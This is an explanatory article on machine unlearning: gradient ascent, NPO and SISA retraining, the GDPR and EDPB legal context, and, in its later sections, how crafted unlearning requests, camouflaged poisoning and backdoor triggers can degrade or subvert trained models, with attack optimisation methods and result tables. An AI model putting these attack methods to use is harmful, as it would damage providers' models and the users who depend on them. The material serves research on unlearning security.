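# Attacks Through Machine Unlearning Requests

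## What does a model do when it is asked to forget?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer influences it. Cao and Yang introduced the idea in 2015, and most of the early motivation came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a database does little if the record still influences a model trained on it. An unlearning request is a demand that the provider, the organisation that runs the model, remove that influence. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) describes how researchers have since extended the term to cover removing copyrighted novels, toxic language, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

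An unlearning request also lets an outsider change a model, so an attacker might want to send one. How much harm it can do depends on how the resulting update is calculated, and that calculation is ordinary training run backwards.

### Training, and what it would mean to undo it

A model is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights, written $w$ for short. Given an input $x$, it assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$. For an image classifier the answers are labels such as "cat"; for a language model they are the possible next pieces of text. Write $p_w(y \mid x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ on input $x$ under weights $w$. The loss measures the error on one record, meaning an input together with its correct answer. A standard choice is

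$$\ell(w; x, y) = -\log p_w(y \mid x),$$

which is zero when the correct answer gets probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Training lowers the average loss over the training set in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient $\nabla_w \ell$, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

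$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w \ell,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Every update builds on all the updates before it, and the program picks its records in random order. For this reason, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain, nobody can look up what one record contributed to the weights of a deep network and subtract it.

The definition of unlearning avoids this problem by specifying what the resulting model should resemble. Let $D$ be the training set and $F$ the forget set, the records that the procedure is told to remove. The retain set, $R = D \setminus F$, contains the remaining records, whose influence should survive. An unlearning algorithm takes the trained model and $F$ (often $R$ as well) and returns a new model, which should resemble one trained from scratch on $R$ alone. Two training runs on the same data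 end in different weights, so Bourtoule and colleagues compare distributions of models. They require that training on a record and then unlearning it produce the same distribution as never having trained on it. Looser definitions allow a small gap between the distributions, and some methods come with a mathematical bound on that gap, known as certified removal.

Successful unlearning need not make the model wrong about the forget set. A model that never saw a particular photograph of a cat will usually still recognise the cat because it learned from other photographs, and the unlearned model should do the same. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) shows that, for a forget set drawn at random, the probability that a retrained model's accuracy on that set differs from its accuracy on fresh test data by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2|F|\epsilon^2)$, where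 $|F|$ is the number of forgotten records. With 1,000 records, the probability of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. A procedure that drives accuracy on such a set far below test accuracy has therefore failed to match a retrained model.

### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model without the forget set, so that none of that data's influence remains. The simplest method is to retrain the whole model, which meets the definition by construction but takes as much compute as the original training.

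Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the retraining needed to delete data with a scheme called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training). The provider splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the provider saves the weights before adding each slice. To delete a record in slice 30 of one shard, the provider loads the weights saved before that slice and retrains from there without the record. The other shards' models don't change.

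The savings are smaller than the design might suggest. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up over full retraining of 4.63 times for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced that loss to about two points. With more shards, each deletion requires less retraining, but every model learns from less data and, according to *SoK* (2026), the provider has more models to train and maintain.

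Work on partitioned retraining continues. *IDSISA* (2026), for instance, keeps the shards and slices but assigns each record to them based on its estimated influence. The approach is mostly no longer considered for large language models. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), even partial retraining takes too much computation to be practical at billions of parameters, and a provider cannot add shards to a model already trained and deployed.

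### Gradient ascent and its repairs

That leaves approximate unlearning, a cheaper update of the existing model that aims to imitate retraining. The baseline method is gradient ascent. It takes the training step, flips the sign, and applies it to the forget set. With $L_F(w)$ for the average loss over the forget set, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \, \nabla_w L_F(w).$$

Training pushed the loss on these records down, so pushing it back up should roughly reverse their effect.

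This invented example of one step uses a linear classifier with 101 features. A record's score is the sum of each weight times the record's value on that feature, and the classifier predicts a positive label when the score is positive. The first 100 features are shared among many records, and each has weight 0.1. The last feature occurs only in the record to be forgotten and has weight 0.5. That record has the value 1 on its own feature, 0 on all the others, and a positive label ($y = +1$), so its score is 0.5.

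Let the loss be minus the label times the score. Its gradient is then minus the label times the record, which is $-1$ for the last weight and 0 for all the others. One ascent step of size 1 adds this gradient to the weights:

$$0.5 + 1 \times (-1) = -0.5.$$

As the sender of the request wanted, the forgotten record's score drops from 0.5 to $-0.5$, and the classifier now gets it wrong. A retained record with the value 0.1 on each shared feature still scores $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, because no shared weight changed.

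Even in this favourable case, the step goes too far if training starts from zero weights, because retraining without the record would leave the last weight at 0. A step of size 0.5 would have landed exactly there, but the update rule gives no way to work out that size. A second step of size 1 would take the weight to $-1.5$ and a third to $-2.5$. A step of this form is not guaranteed to match retraining in a neural network, but it does so exactly for a linear learner that *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses. Training that learner adds up label times record over the whole training set, so subtracting label times record for the forgotten record leaves what retraining without it would have produced.

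The overshoot also occurs with the standard logarithmic loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, in a linear classifier with this loss, the gradient on an already forgotten record stays about as large as the record itself. Each further step therefore moves the weights by about the same amount, and because the loss has no upper limit, the ascent never converges. In language models, they observed what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the quality of forgetting improves briefly, then declines along with general performance, and the output becomes gibberish.

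The usual repair is a second term that holds the rest of the model in place. Gradient difference adds the average loss over the retain set, $L_R(w)$, and minimises

$$-L_F(w) + L_R(w).$$

The first term raises the error on the forget set while the second keeps the error on the retain set low. The other common variant penalises drift from the old model. With $p_{\text{old}}$ for the model's probabilities before unlearning, it minimises

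$$-L_F(w) + \operatorname*{avg}_{x \in R} \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_w(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{p_w(y \mid x)}$, which is zero when the old and new probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. For a language model, the average is taken over every position in the retained texts. Both variants are still common baselines, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

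Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the forgetting term itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains language models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget-set record as a rejected answer with no preferred partner, and minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(w) = \frac{2}{\beta}\operatorname*{avg}_{(x,y) \in F} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

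Here $\beta$ is a positive number that the provider chooses. The loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is the gradient-ascent one with each record multiplied by a weight,

$$\frac{2\,p_w(y \mid x)^\beta}{p_w(y \mid x)^\beta + p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^\beta}.$$

At the start, the two probabilities are equal, the weight is 1, and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the forgotten answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, it is about 0.18 when the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and about 0.02 at a hundredth. In a simplified logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this slowing disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent again.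 NPO is therefore a slower form of gradient ascent, and *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) classes it as an ascent method.

### How well the approximations work on honest requests

Unlearning can appear to work well on small requests made in good faith. Huang and colleagues unlearned 100 randomly chosen training images from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The classifier then correctly labeled about 87% of the forgotten images, 88% of the test images and 99% of the retained ones, which is close to what retraining should give. However, they had chosen the settings to get that result, and a provider rarely has a retrained model to tune against.

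Mavrothalassitis and colleagues made a stricter comparison, between the predictions of 100 unlearned image classifiers and those of 100 retrained ones. They ran gradient ascent under many settings, with and without descent steps on the retain set. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it, which they attribute to correlation between the forget set and the retain set. In the invented example, the forgotten record had a feature that no other record shared. Real records overlap, so a step that raises the loss on one also raises it on similar records. In one correlated logistic-regression case, combined ascent and descent moves the weights away from the retrained solution from the first step, so the original model is closer to the retrained one than the unlearned model is.

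*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the main early benchmark for unlearning in language models, trained models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then had them unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model trained without them is a true reference. The score for forgetting is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models' answers; above 0.05, the test cannot reliably tell them apart. With 2 authors to forget, none of the four methods (gradient ascent, the two variants above, and training the model to answer "I don't know") reached that threshold. With more authors, the runs that forgot well left models too damaged to use. In a gradient-difference run, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors and less on real ones, while general knowledge hardly changed. Loss of performance or knowledge beyond what the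 request should have removed is called over-unlearning, and here it occurred without an attacker.

NPO did better on the same benchmark. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, only NPO methods passed the 0.05 mark when the model had to forget 10 authors. With 20 authors, only NPO plus a retain loss passed it while keeping the model useful. The results come from the method's inventors and cover one dataset, but they fit the theory, and the gap was wide.

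### Removing records and removing knowledge

So far, "forgetting" has meant erasing the influence of listed records. Many requests concern something larger, such as everything a model has learned about a person. Suppose 40 articles in a training set mention a novelist, and she asks the provider to delete one. If the other 39 contain the same facts, a model retrained without that article would answer questions about her as before, so the correct response is to change almost nothing. If she instead asks the provider to remove all information about her from the model, the provider has to erase the influence of all 40 articles, including any she did not list.

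Triantafillou and colleagues call the first task untraining and reserve "unlearning" for the second. They define the reference for untraining as a model retrained without the forget set $F$. For unlearning a subject, the reference is a model retrained without any of the training records on that subject, and $F$ is only a sample of those records. The algorithm has to generalise from the sample, much as training generalises from examples. The sample does not determine how far the algorithm should generalise, since the same few records could represent one novelist or a whole literary school.

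Most of the literature uses one word for both tasks, and it is often unclear which task an algorithm performs. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that language models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the exact text in the forget set but still produced paraphrases with the same content. This is a failure if the aim was to remove the knowledge, but possibly not if the aim was to remove the record. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removing the influence of data from a model's weights from suppressing information in its outputs, and warns that people who treat the two as interchangeable will misjudge what a method can do for legal compliance.

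### The assumption in the definition

The standard definition of unlearning requires the forget set to be a subset of the training data, $F \subset D$. Huang and colleagues observe that the literature rarely considers what happens when this condition is false, and an attacker who breaks it on purpose can ruin a model. Full retraining is unaffected, because removing a record that was never in the training set leaves the set unchanged. Gradient ascent is vulnerable because it computes a gradient for any pair of input and answer, whether or not the model ever trained on it. With language models, the condition may not hold even in honest use. Researchers often start from large pretrained models whose training data they do not control, and, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, their forget sets may contain text that was never in that data.

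## Why does forget data come from outside, and what can an attacker control?

Most existing approaches to unlearning in language models require the person asking for unlearning to supply a forget set that contains the unwanted information, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Anchors to Supervision*. An outsider therefore writes part of the input to the weight update. If a provider could look up every training record about a person, it could build the forget set itself from those records, and $F \subset D$ would always hold.

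### Who sends it

In most of the literature, unlearning requests come from people who exercise a legal right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of the European Economic Area, called erasure one of the most frequently exercised data rights and the subject of many complaints (EDPB, 2026). That finding covers erasure in general, from customer databases as well as AI models. A request to a model's provider may cover one record or a whole category. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of face recognition, where the model treats each person's face as a separate class, so a user who leaves the service is asking it to forget an entire class.

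Forget data can also come from rights holders. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles in training. A publisher can send exact copies of its texts, but it can't know which copies, excerpts or quotations the provider collected.

Users who report false or harmful output may have no training record to point to. Suppose a chatbot says a dentist was convicted of fraud, and no such conviction exists. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, false statements like this come from associations tangled together in the weights, not from a specific training example. To use gradient ascent anyway, someone must first write a record, perhaps a question about the dentist paired with the false answer. The dentist's honest request then breaks the condition $F \subset D$, just as an attacker's would.

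The last channel is federated learning, a way of training one model on data held in many places. A server sends the current model to its clients, such as hospitals or phones. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the changed weights, and the server combines them. The raw data never leaves the client, so the server could not assemble a forget set. Shafi K. P. and colleagues describe two ways to unlearn in this setting. The server can run unlearning on the shared model and send it out again, or a client can run unlearning on its downloaded copy and upload the result.

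### Why the provider can't find the records itself

Providers of large models often don't know what they have collected. The EDPB concedes this in draft guidance on web scraping for training data, according to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law-firm analysis. A crawler that takes whatever it finds collects personal data that the provider cannot inventory.

A complete, searchable copy of the corpus would only partly help a provider find the passages about a person. A search for a name returns passages about everyone who shares it and misses those that identify the person only by job, address or family relation. The person can often tell which passages are about them, but the provider has no comparable way of knowing.

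The provider may not have kept the corpus either. Huang and colleagues treat this as realistic when they test defences, and consider a provider that stores only short fingerprints of its training images because full copies take too much space. Li and colleagues design their method for a provider that cannot access the original corpus once the model is in service.

It is still unclear what a requester should send, a question Ren, Xing and colleagues discuss in their 2025 survey *SoK*. A request that names only a concept is often too vague to act on, because it doesn't specify which facts to remove. A request that includes a body of text is more definite, but these texts follow no standard and vary in quality. Ren and colleagues looked for real services that had resolved the question and found no commercial product that explicitly offered unlearning or claimed to use it.

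The survey also considers requests that deliberately include poisoned data, and cites an experiment in which such data degraded a language model. Two of its other observations make the problem harder. A well-matched retain set limits the damage from unlearning, but a provider can't easily prepare one without knowing in advance what people will ask it to forget. And in work that the survey cites, using a random 5% of a forget set produced forgetting comparable to using all of it. This means an honest requester need not track down every document, but it also suggests that an attacker may not need to send much data.

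Li and colleagues point out that requesters also face a risk, because they have to upload the material they want removed, and it leaks a second time if the provider mishandles it. A submitted forget set may also include other people's data, which the provider would then unlearn without those people having asked. Li and colleagues propose that the requester send only a name or short description, from which the provider generates the forget set.

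### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand deletion of their personal data when, for example, the data is no longer necessary, the organisation processed it unlawfully, or they have withdrawn their consent. It predates large language models and does not mention model weights. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them. Under a 2024 amendment, Assembly Bill 1008, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The amendment makes it harder to argue that a model contains no personal information merely because it stores numbers, but it does not specify how a provider should carry out a deletion.

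European regulators have said more about what erasure requires than about how to achieve it. A report published by the EDPB (2025) compares machine-learning models to lossy compression of their training data. On this view, the provider must delete both the personal data it used for training and the influence of that data on the trained model. Deleting that influence is close to the technical definition of unlearning.

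The EDPB is more modest about what is possible in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), where, Privacy World reports, it accepts that nobody can really delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. The draft relies instead on measures around the model. For sensitive data, these range from precise criteria before collection, through deletion from datasets straight after it, to output filters on the finished system, according to *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The law firm Reed Smith adds in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* that developers must let people opt out before collection starts. The board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026, and the consultation runs until 30 October, so the text may change.

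Privacy World objects that a filter only hides the data, which stays in the model's weights. The EU's Court of Justice gave search engines some latitude over sensitive data because they can remove a result for one person on request, and anyone can verify the removal. Privacy World's best argument is that the EDPB draft extends this reasoning to scraped training data, although a trained model has no equivalent of removing one result. It concludes that, in practice, a provider complies mostly by keeping a good record of its efforts.

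Regulators can order more than an individual can request. According to the lawyer Odia Kagan's summary of the EDPB's position on models developed with unlawfully processed data, regulators can order measures ranging from a fine to erasure of the dataset or the model itself, depending on proportionality and whether retraining is possible.

The law treats data as either deleted or not. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that removal from a model is a matter of degree, and that existing checks can give only probabilistic assurance that it worked. A provider that changes its model's weights to comply with the law takes on the risks of unlearning and still can't prove that the data is gone.

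### What providers do today

A provider can act on a request in three broad ways. It can use an output filter to block answers about the requester, remove the requester's records from the training data for its next model, or change the weights of the deployed model. Only the last is machine unlearning as defined here, and there is little sign that large developers offer it.

In October 2024, Huang and colleagues judged their own attack to be low-risk because unlearning was not yet widely deployed. Around the same time, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* that AI service providers were working to integrate unlearning into their products. In June 2025, *SoK* still found no company claiming to use it in a commercial product. The EDPB's draft of July 2026, which treats filters as a main remedy and true deletion as out of reach, is also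 consistent with limited deployment.

In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block output for prompts such as his name but could not correct the date.

This evidence covers only what providers say and offer in public. A company could run gradient ascent internally on a batch of requests without announcing it, and *SoK*'s search would not have found that. Even so, large developers probably answer most individual requests with filters and changes to future data. There also seems to be no publicly documented case of someone using an unlearning request to damage a deployed model. The attacks that Liu and colleagues catalogue are researchers' own experiments.

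Which attacks are possible depends on the remedy the provider chooses. An output filter doesn't change the weights, so a hostile request can at worst make the system withhold things it should say. Removing records from future training data has the same effect as exact unlearning, but only once the next model is trained, so a request to remove an invented record does no harm. But an attacker who planted harmful records before training, along with others that hide them, could in principle still benefit when the provider removes the hiding records and retrains. Changing the weights of the live model exposes the provider to every attack described below.

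### What the attacker controls

The table sorts attackers by the part of the process they control. The last column classifies them following Liu and colleagues, who call an attack direct if it happens entirely at the unlearning stage and preconditioned if the attacker has to prepare the training data beforehand.

| The attacker controls | Are the submitted records in the training set? | Is preparation needed before training? | Place in Liu and colleagues' split |
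|---|---|---|---|
| Only the content of a request | Not if they are crafted | No | Direct |
| The choice among their own genuine records | Yes | No | Direct by timing, but see below |
| Records planted before training | Yes | Yes | Preconditioned |
| The unlearning process | Makes no difference | No | None |

An attacker who controls **only the content of a request** needs the least access, since anyone who can file a request qualifies. They can submit crafted records, which they have altered or invented. They can also make a proxy request, asking the provider to forget a subject they have every right to raise because they expect the update to damage knowledge of something else. A check for false records won't detect a proxy request, because it contains none.

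Someone with many records in the training set can choose which of them to withdraw. Huang and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 image classifier. For each size of forget set, they drew 3,000 random selections of genuine training images and unlearned each selection by gradient ascent. With ten images, a typical selection left the model with an error of 3.8% on the retained data, and the most damaging one raised it to 30.9%.

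This looks hard to exploit in practice. The attacker must own enough records to choose among and be able to predict which selection will do damage. One person's contribution to a web-scale corpus is small, so a stock-photo agency or a group of users acting together would be better placed. Retraining does not entirely remove the problem. Huang and colleagues found that exact unlearning is also sensitive to the selection, more so when the forget set is large. This makes sense because a model retrained without most of its examples of a rare category will be bad at that category, even if the provider carries out the retraining correctly.

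**Records planted before training.** Here the attacker contributes data twice over. Some of it is poison, $D_p$, and some of it is camouflage records, $D_m$, whose job is to cancel the poison's effect. With $D_c$ for everyone else's clean data, the provider trains on

$$D = D_p \cup D_m \cup D_c,$$

and the resulting model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the provider to delete $D_m$. If unlearning works as intended, the result resembles a model trained on $D_p \cup D_c$, in which nothing holds the poison back.

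The attacker must get data into the training set early and later be entitled to request a deletion. When the provider scrapes the web, publishing a page may be enough to get data in. Liu and colleagues also describe a variant without separate poison, in which the attacker plants training data that the model comes to rely on, so the model becomes less useful when the provider removes that data.

An attacker who runs the unlearning process doesn't need a cleverly chosen forget set. They can set the number of gradient ascent steps, and too many steps ruin the model. Within a company, this attacker would be an employee or contractor. In federated learning, it can be an ordinary participant, because a client that does its own unlearning uploads the changed weights, and the server may be unable to check independently how the client produced them.

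### Where the direct and preconditioned split runs out

Liu and colleagues sort attackers into people who contribute data, people who request unlearning and people who query the model. One attacker can hold several of these roles, and each additional role strengthens their position. The last row of the table fits none of these categories because they don't include whoever carries out the unlearning.

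They define direct attacks by timing and add that the submitted records are not in the training set. A provider can therefore stop a direct attack by checking each submitted record against its training data, for instance by comparing hashes (short codes computed from a file). This check does not stop a preconditioned attack, because the camouflage records were in the training set.

The selection experiment by Huang and colleagues doesn't fit this scheme. It is direct by the definition because it needs no preparation before training, yet all its records are genuine and would pass a perfect authenticity check. A proxy request can also pass. Whether the attacker prepared in advance is a separate question from whether the records are authentic, so a provider that checks only authenticity addresses only some direct attacks.

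Experiments also differ in what the attacker knows, which matters when comparing them. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only query the model. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box category between them for anyone with partial knowledge of the model, the data or the algorithms. Attackers in the same category can still know different things. For example, Huang and colleagues' main black-box attacker cannot see the weights but knows which unlearning algorithm the provider uses and holds some of the training data. They consider this access to data reasonable because a data owner who files a request has usually contributed records already.

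Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall performance, while a targeted one causes chosen errors on chosen inputs. Others aim to make unlearning require more computation or make the model less fair. A separate privacy harm occurs when someone compares the model's answers before and after unlearning to work out what the provider deleted.

### How this differs from ordinary data poisoning

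Data poisoning means putting malicious records into a model's training set. It can be untargeted, with enough bad data to lower accuracy overall, or targeted at particular inputs. The best-known targeted form is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. Shafi K. P. and colleagues describe it with two conditions. Write $f$ for the trained model, $x$ for a clean input with correct answer $y$, $\Delta$ for the trigger and $y_t$ for the answer the attacker wants. Then

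$$f(x) = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x + \Delta) = y_t.$$

The attacker adds records to the training data that contain the trigger and carry the label $y_t$. A model trained on these records learns to predict $y_t$ when the trigger is present, and tests on clean inputs do not reveal this.

An attacker who poisons training data has to act before training and guess how the finished model will respond, whereas one who sends an unlearning request can first study the finished model, as far as their access allows, and design the records for it. The request also arrives after the provider has tested and released the model, so once the provider carries it out, the earlier test results no longer apply to the model people are using.

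The request also concentrates the attacker's influence. Training averages the gradient over the whole training set, whereas the forgetting term in gradient ascent averages it over the forget set alone, and the attacker may have written every record in that set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a single poisoned image has 1/50,000 of the weight in the training average. In a forget set of ten images it has a tenth of the weight, which is 5,000 times as much. It doesn't necessarily do 5,000 times the damage, because training passes over the data many times, unlearning is usually short, and a retain term may counteract the forgetting term.

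A provider also has less freedom to refuse an erasure request than to reject training data. It can drop any web page from its training data without giving a reason, but it has to answer an erasure request, although it may check who is asking and can refuse on certain lawful grounds.

At present, the advantages of poisoning probably outweigh those of attacking directly through unlearning requests. Poisoning can be anonymous, while a person who files an erasure request generally has to say who they are. It also works against any provider that trains on data from strangers, as most developers of large models do. A direct attack needs a provider that changes its weights in response to requests, and few seem to do that.

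An attacker can combine data poisoning with an unlearning request. In a preconditioned attack, the attacker first poisons the training data, then uses a deletion to activate the poison. Providers also have a reason besides privacy law to adopt unlearning, because, as Liu and colleagues describe, it can remove poisoned records discovered only after training. If a provider builds an unlearning tool for its own repairs and later lets outside requests feed into it, it would give attackers the access that direct attacks need.

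## Can a request for data the model never saw ruin it?

Gradient ascent also works on records from outside the training set, so Huang and colleagues could ruin image classifiers by asking for 10 to 100 pictures to be unlearned. In their strongest results, where the attacker could read the model's weights and knew how the provider unlearns, accuracy on fresh test images fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 (random guessing would get 10%) and to 0.4% on ImageNet. Attackers with less access generally did less damage, but the damage was often still large.

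### The attacker's problem

The attack has two levels. At the inner level, the provider runs its usual unlearning procedure on the submitted records. At the outer level, the attacker chooses those records so that the resulting model does badly on everything else. Write $X$ for the inputs the attacker submits and $U(w, X)$ for the weights after the provider has unlearned them. The attacker looks for

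$$\max_{X} \; L_R\big(U(w, X)\big),$$

the forget set that makes the loss on the retain set as high as possible after unlearning. In the main experiments the attacker starts from genuine training images, keeps their labels and changes only the pixels. If the provider takes one step of gradient ascent, the pixels determine the gradient, the gradient determines the new weights, and the new weights determine how well the model does on the retain set. The provider follows its procedure correctly throughout.

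### The linear example with a hostile sender

In the linear example, the classifier's 100 shared features each had a weight of 0.1. Forgetting the genuine record changed only the last weight, and the retained record, which had a value of 0.1 on each shared feature, kept its score of 1.

Now suppose the sender adds 0.12 to each of the record's 100 shared features before submitting it. The gradient for every shared weight, which was zero before, is now $-0.12$. One ascent step of size 1 gives

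$$0.1 + 1 \times (-0.12) = -0.02$$

for each of them, and the retained record's score becomes $100 \times (-0.02) \times 0.1 = -0.2$. The classifier now gets it wrong, although nobody asked for anything about that record to change. The last weight still goes from 0.5 to $-0.5$, exactly as in the honest case. A provider that checked only whether the original record had been forgotten would see the result it expected.

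The attack works because every change lowers the retained record's score, for a total drop of $100 \times 0.12 \times 0.1 = 1.2$. If the sender had added or subtracted 0.12 at random, most of the effects would have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by only about 0.12.

With more features, each change can be smaller. Suppose the classifier had 10,000 shared features, each with weight 0.01, and the retained record had the value 0.01 on each. Its score would still be 1, and adding 0.012 to each shared feature of the forgotten record would again bring it down to $-0.2$. The total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is 1.2 in both cases, which is more than the length of the original record. But having many features spreads the change so thinly that no single feature looks odd. Even a CIFAR-10 image, with 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, has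 3,072 values.

Huang and colleagues prove a related result for a linear learner whose weight vector is the sum of each training record multiplied by its label. The attacker moves each submitted record a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the weight vector, or in the opposite direction if the record's label is negative. When the provider subtracts that record, the weight vector gets shorter by an extra $\varepsilon$. With $n$ training records of length about 1, the vector is about $\sqrt{n}$ long, so slightly more than $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ altered records reverse it. The reversed model misclassifies every retained record. For 10,000 training records and changes of size 0.1, this takes roughly 1,000 altered records. The attacker needs to know the weights and their own records, but nobody else's data.

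The theorem only partly explains what happens in neural networks. It requires more features than the square of the number of training records, so 10,000 records would need more than 100 million features. In that range the learner fits its training data perfectly but can't do well on new data. The proof also has the provider subtract the sum over all submitted records, so the attacker gains by sending more. In the neural-network experiments the provider averages over the forget set, which removes that advantage. Huang and colleagues suspect that the damage in networks occurs instead because small changes to pixels produce larger changes in the gradient.

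### Finding the changes in a neural network

An attacker can work out from a linear model's weights which changes do harm. No such formula exists for a neural network, so the attacker has to search for them.

A white-box attacker can copy the model and run the provider's update on the copy. For each pixel in the submitted images, they calculate how the retain loss after unlearning would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation works backwards from the retain loss through the new weights and the gradient to the pixels. Because the update already contains a gradient, this requires second derivatives, which standard deep-learning software can handle without writing out the full table of them. The attacker then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the retain loss, and repeats. Meta-learning uses a related technique, differentiating through training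 rather than unlearning, to find good starting weights for a model. The attacker's search took about 72 seconds on one data-centre GPU for CIFAR-10 and under half an hour for ImageNet.

A black-box attacker can't calculate that direction, so they have to estimate it. They try a small random change to the images, then its opposite, and compare the retain loss after unlearning each version. The difference shows how steeply the loss rises along that random direction. Many such trials give a rough estimate of the direction a white-box attacker would calculate. But each trial yields only one number, while ten CIFAR-10 images contain 30,720 values and 100 images contain ten times as many, so the estimate gets worse as the request grows.

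This "black-box" attacker is stronger than the name suggests. The attacker compares the model's losses after unlearning, so somebody has to run the unlearning procedure thousands of times from the same starting weights and let the attacker measure each result. A customer who can only query a deployed model can't get these measurements. A more realistic outsider would train a substitute model, find a harmful forget set for it, and hope that the same images also damage the provider's model.

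### What happened to the image classifiers

Huang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, from a 2023 unlearning competition for CIFAR-10, and a larger network, ResNeXt-50, for ImageNet. They randomly drew five forget sets of each size and compared unlearning the original images with unlearning altered ones. The table gives the average additional loss of retain-set accuracy, in percentage points, when the provider used plain gradient ascent.

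| Images in the request | White-box, CIFAR-10 | White-box, ImageNet | Substitute model, CIFAR-10 | Black-box, CIFAR-10 | Black-box, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 32.0 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 79.6 | 29.4 | 27.0 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 11.9 | 26.4 |

The white-box attack ruined the CIFAR-10 model at every request size. On ImageNet, the attack was unreliable with ten images. The worst of the five sets reduced accuracy by 71 points, but the average drop was less than half of that. With 100 images, all five sets ruined the model. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals. Huang and colleagues could also damage a single CIFAR-10 class by targeting the loss on that class instead of the whole retain set, while the other classes lost less than 10 points.

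Huang and colleagues got these numbers by searching over attack settings and keeping the most damaging result. That is a fair measure for a white-box attacker, who can run the same search on a copy of the model before sending any requests. An attacker who has to choose settings without testing them would probably do less damage.

The two common repairs to gradient ascent gave no visible protection. With a loss on the retain set added (gradient difference) or a penalty for drifting from the old model (the KL variant), the most damaging requests still lowered performance by 89 to 97 points. However, the provider processed up to 128 records at a time and passed over the forget set once, so every request led to a single large update. The KL penalty starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so it can only pull the model back from the second step onwards. The gradient of the retain loss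 is also close to zero at the start, because the model already fits its training data well. The repairs could therefore do little in a single update, and the experiments don't show whether they would help in a longer procedure that alternates between forgetting and repairing.

Huang and colleagues crafted requests of 20 images against one of the three methods and had the provider use a different one. The largest losses stayed between 91 and 95 points in every combination. They conclude that the attacker does not need to know which algorithm the provider runs. That is true for these three methods, but partly because they are nearly the same algorithm when the provider makes only a single update.

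The substitute-model results are probably the best evidence of what an outsider could do. Ten images crafted on a separately trained ResNet-18, without any access to the target model's weights, made the target lose 48 points on average. With 100 images the average loss was under 4 points, so sending more records made the attack much weaker. The substitute had the same architecture as the target and had trained on the same dataset. An attacker would find it much harder to build so close a copy of a commercial model.

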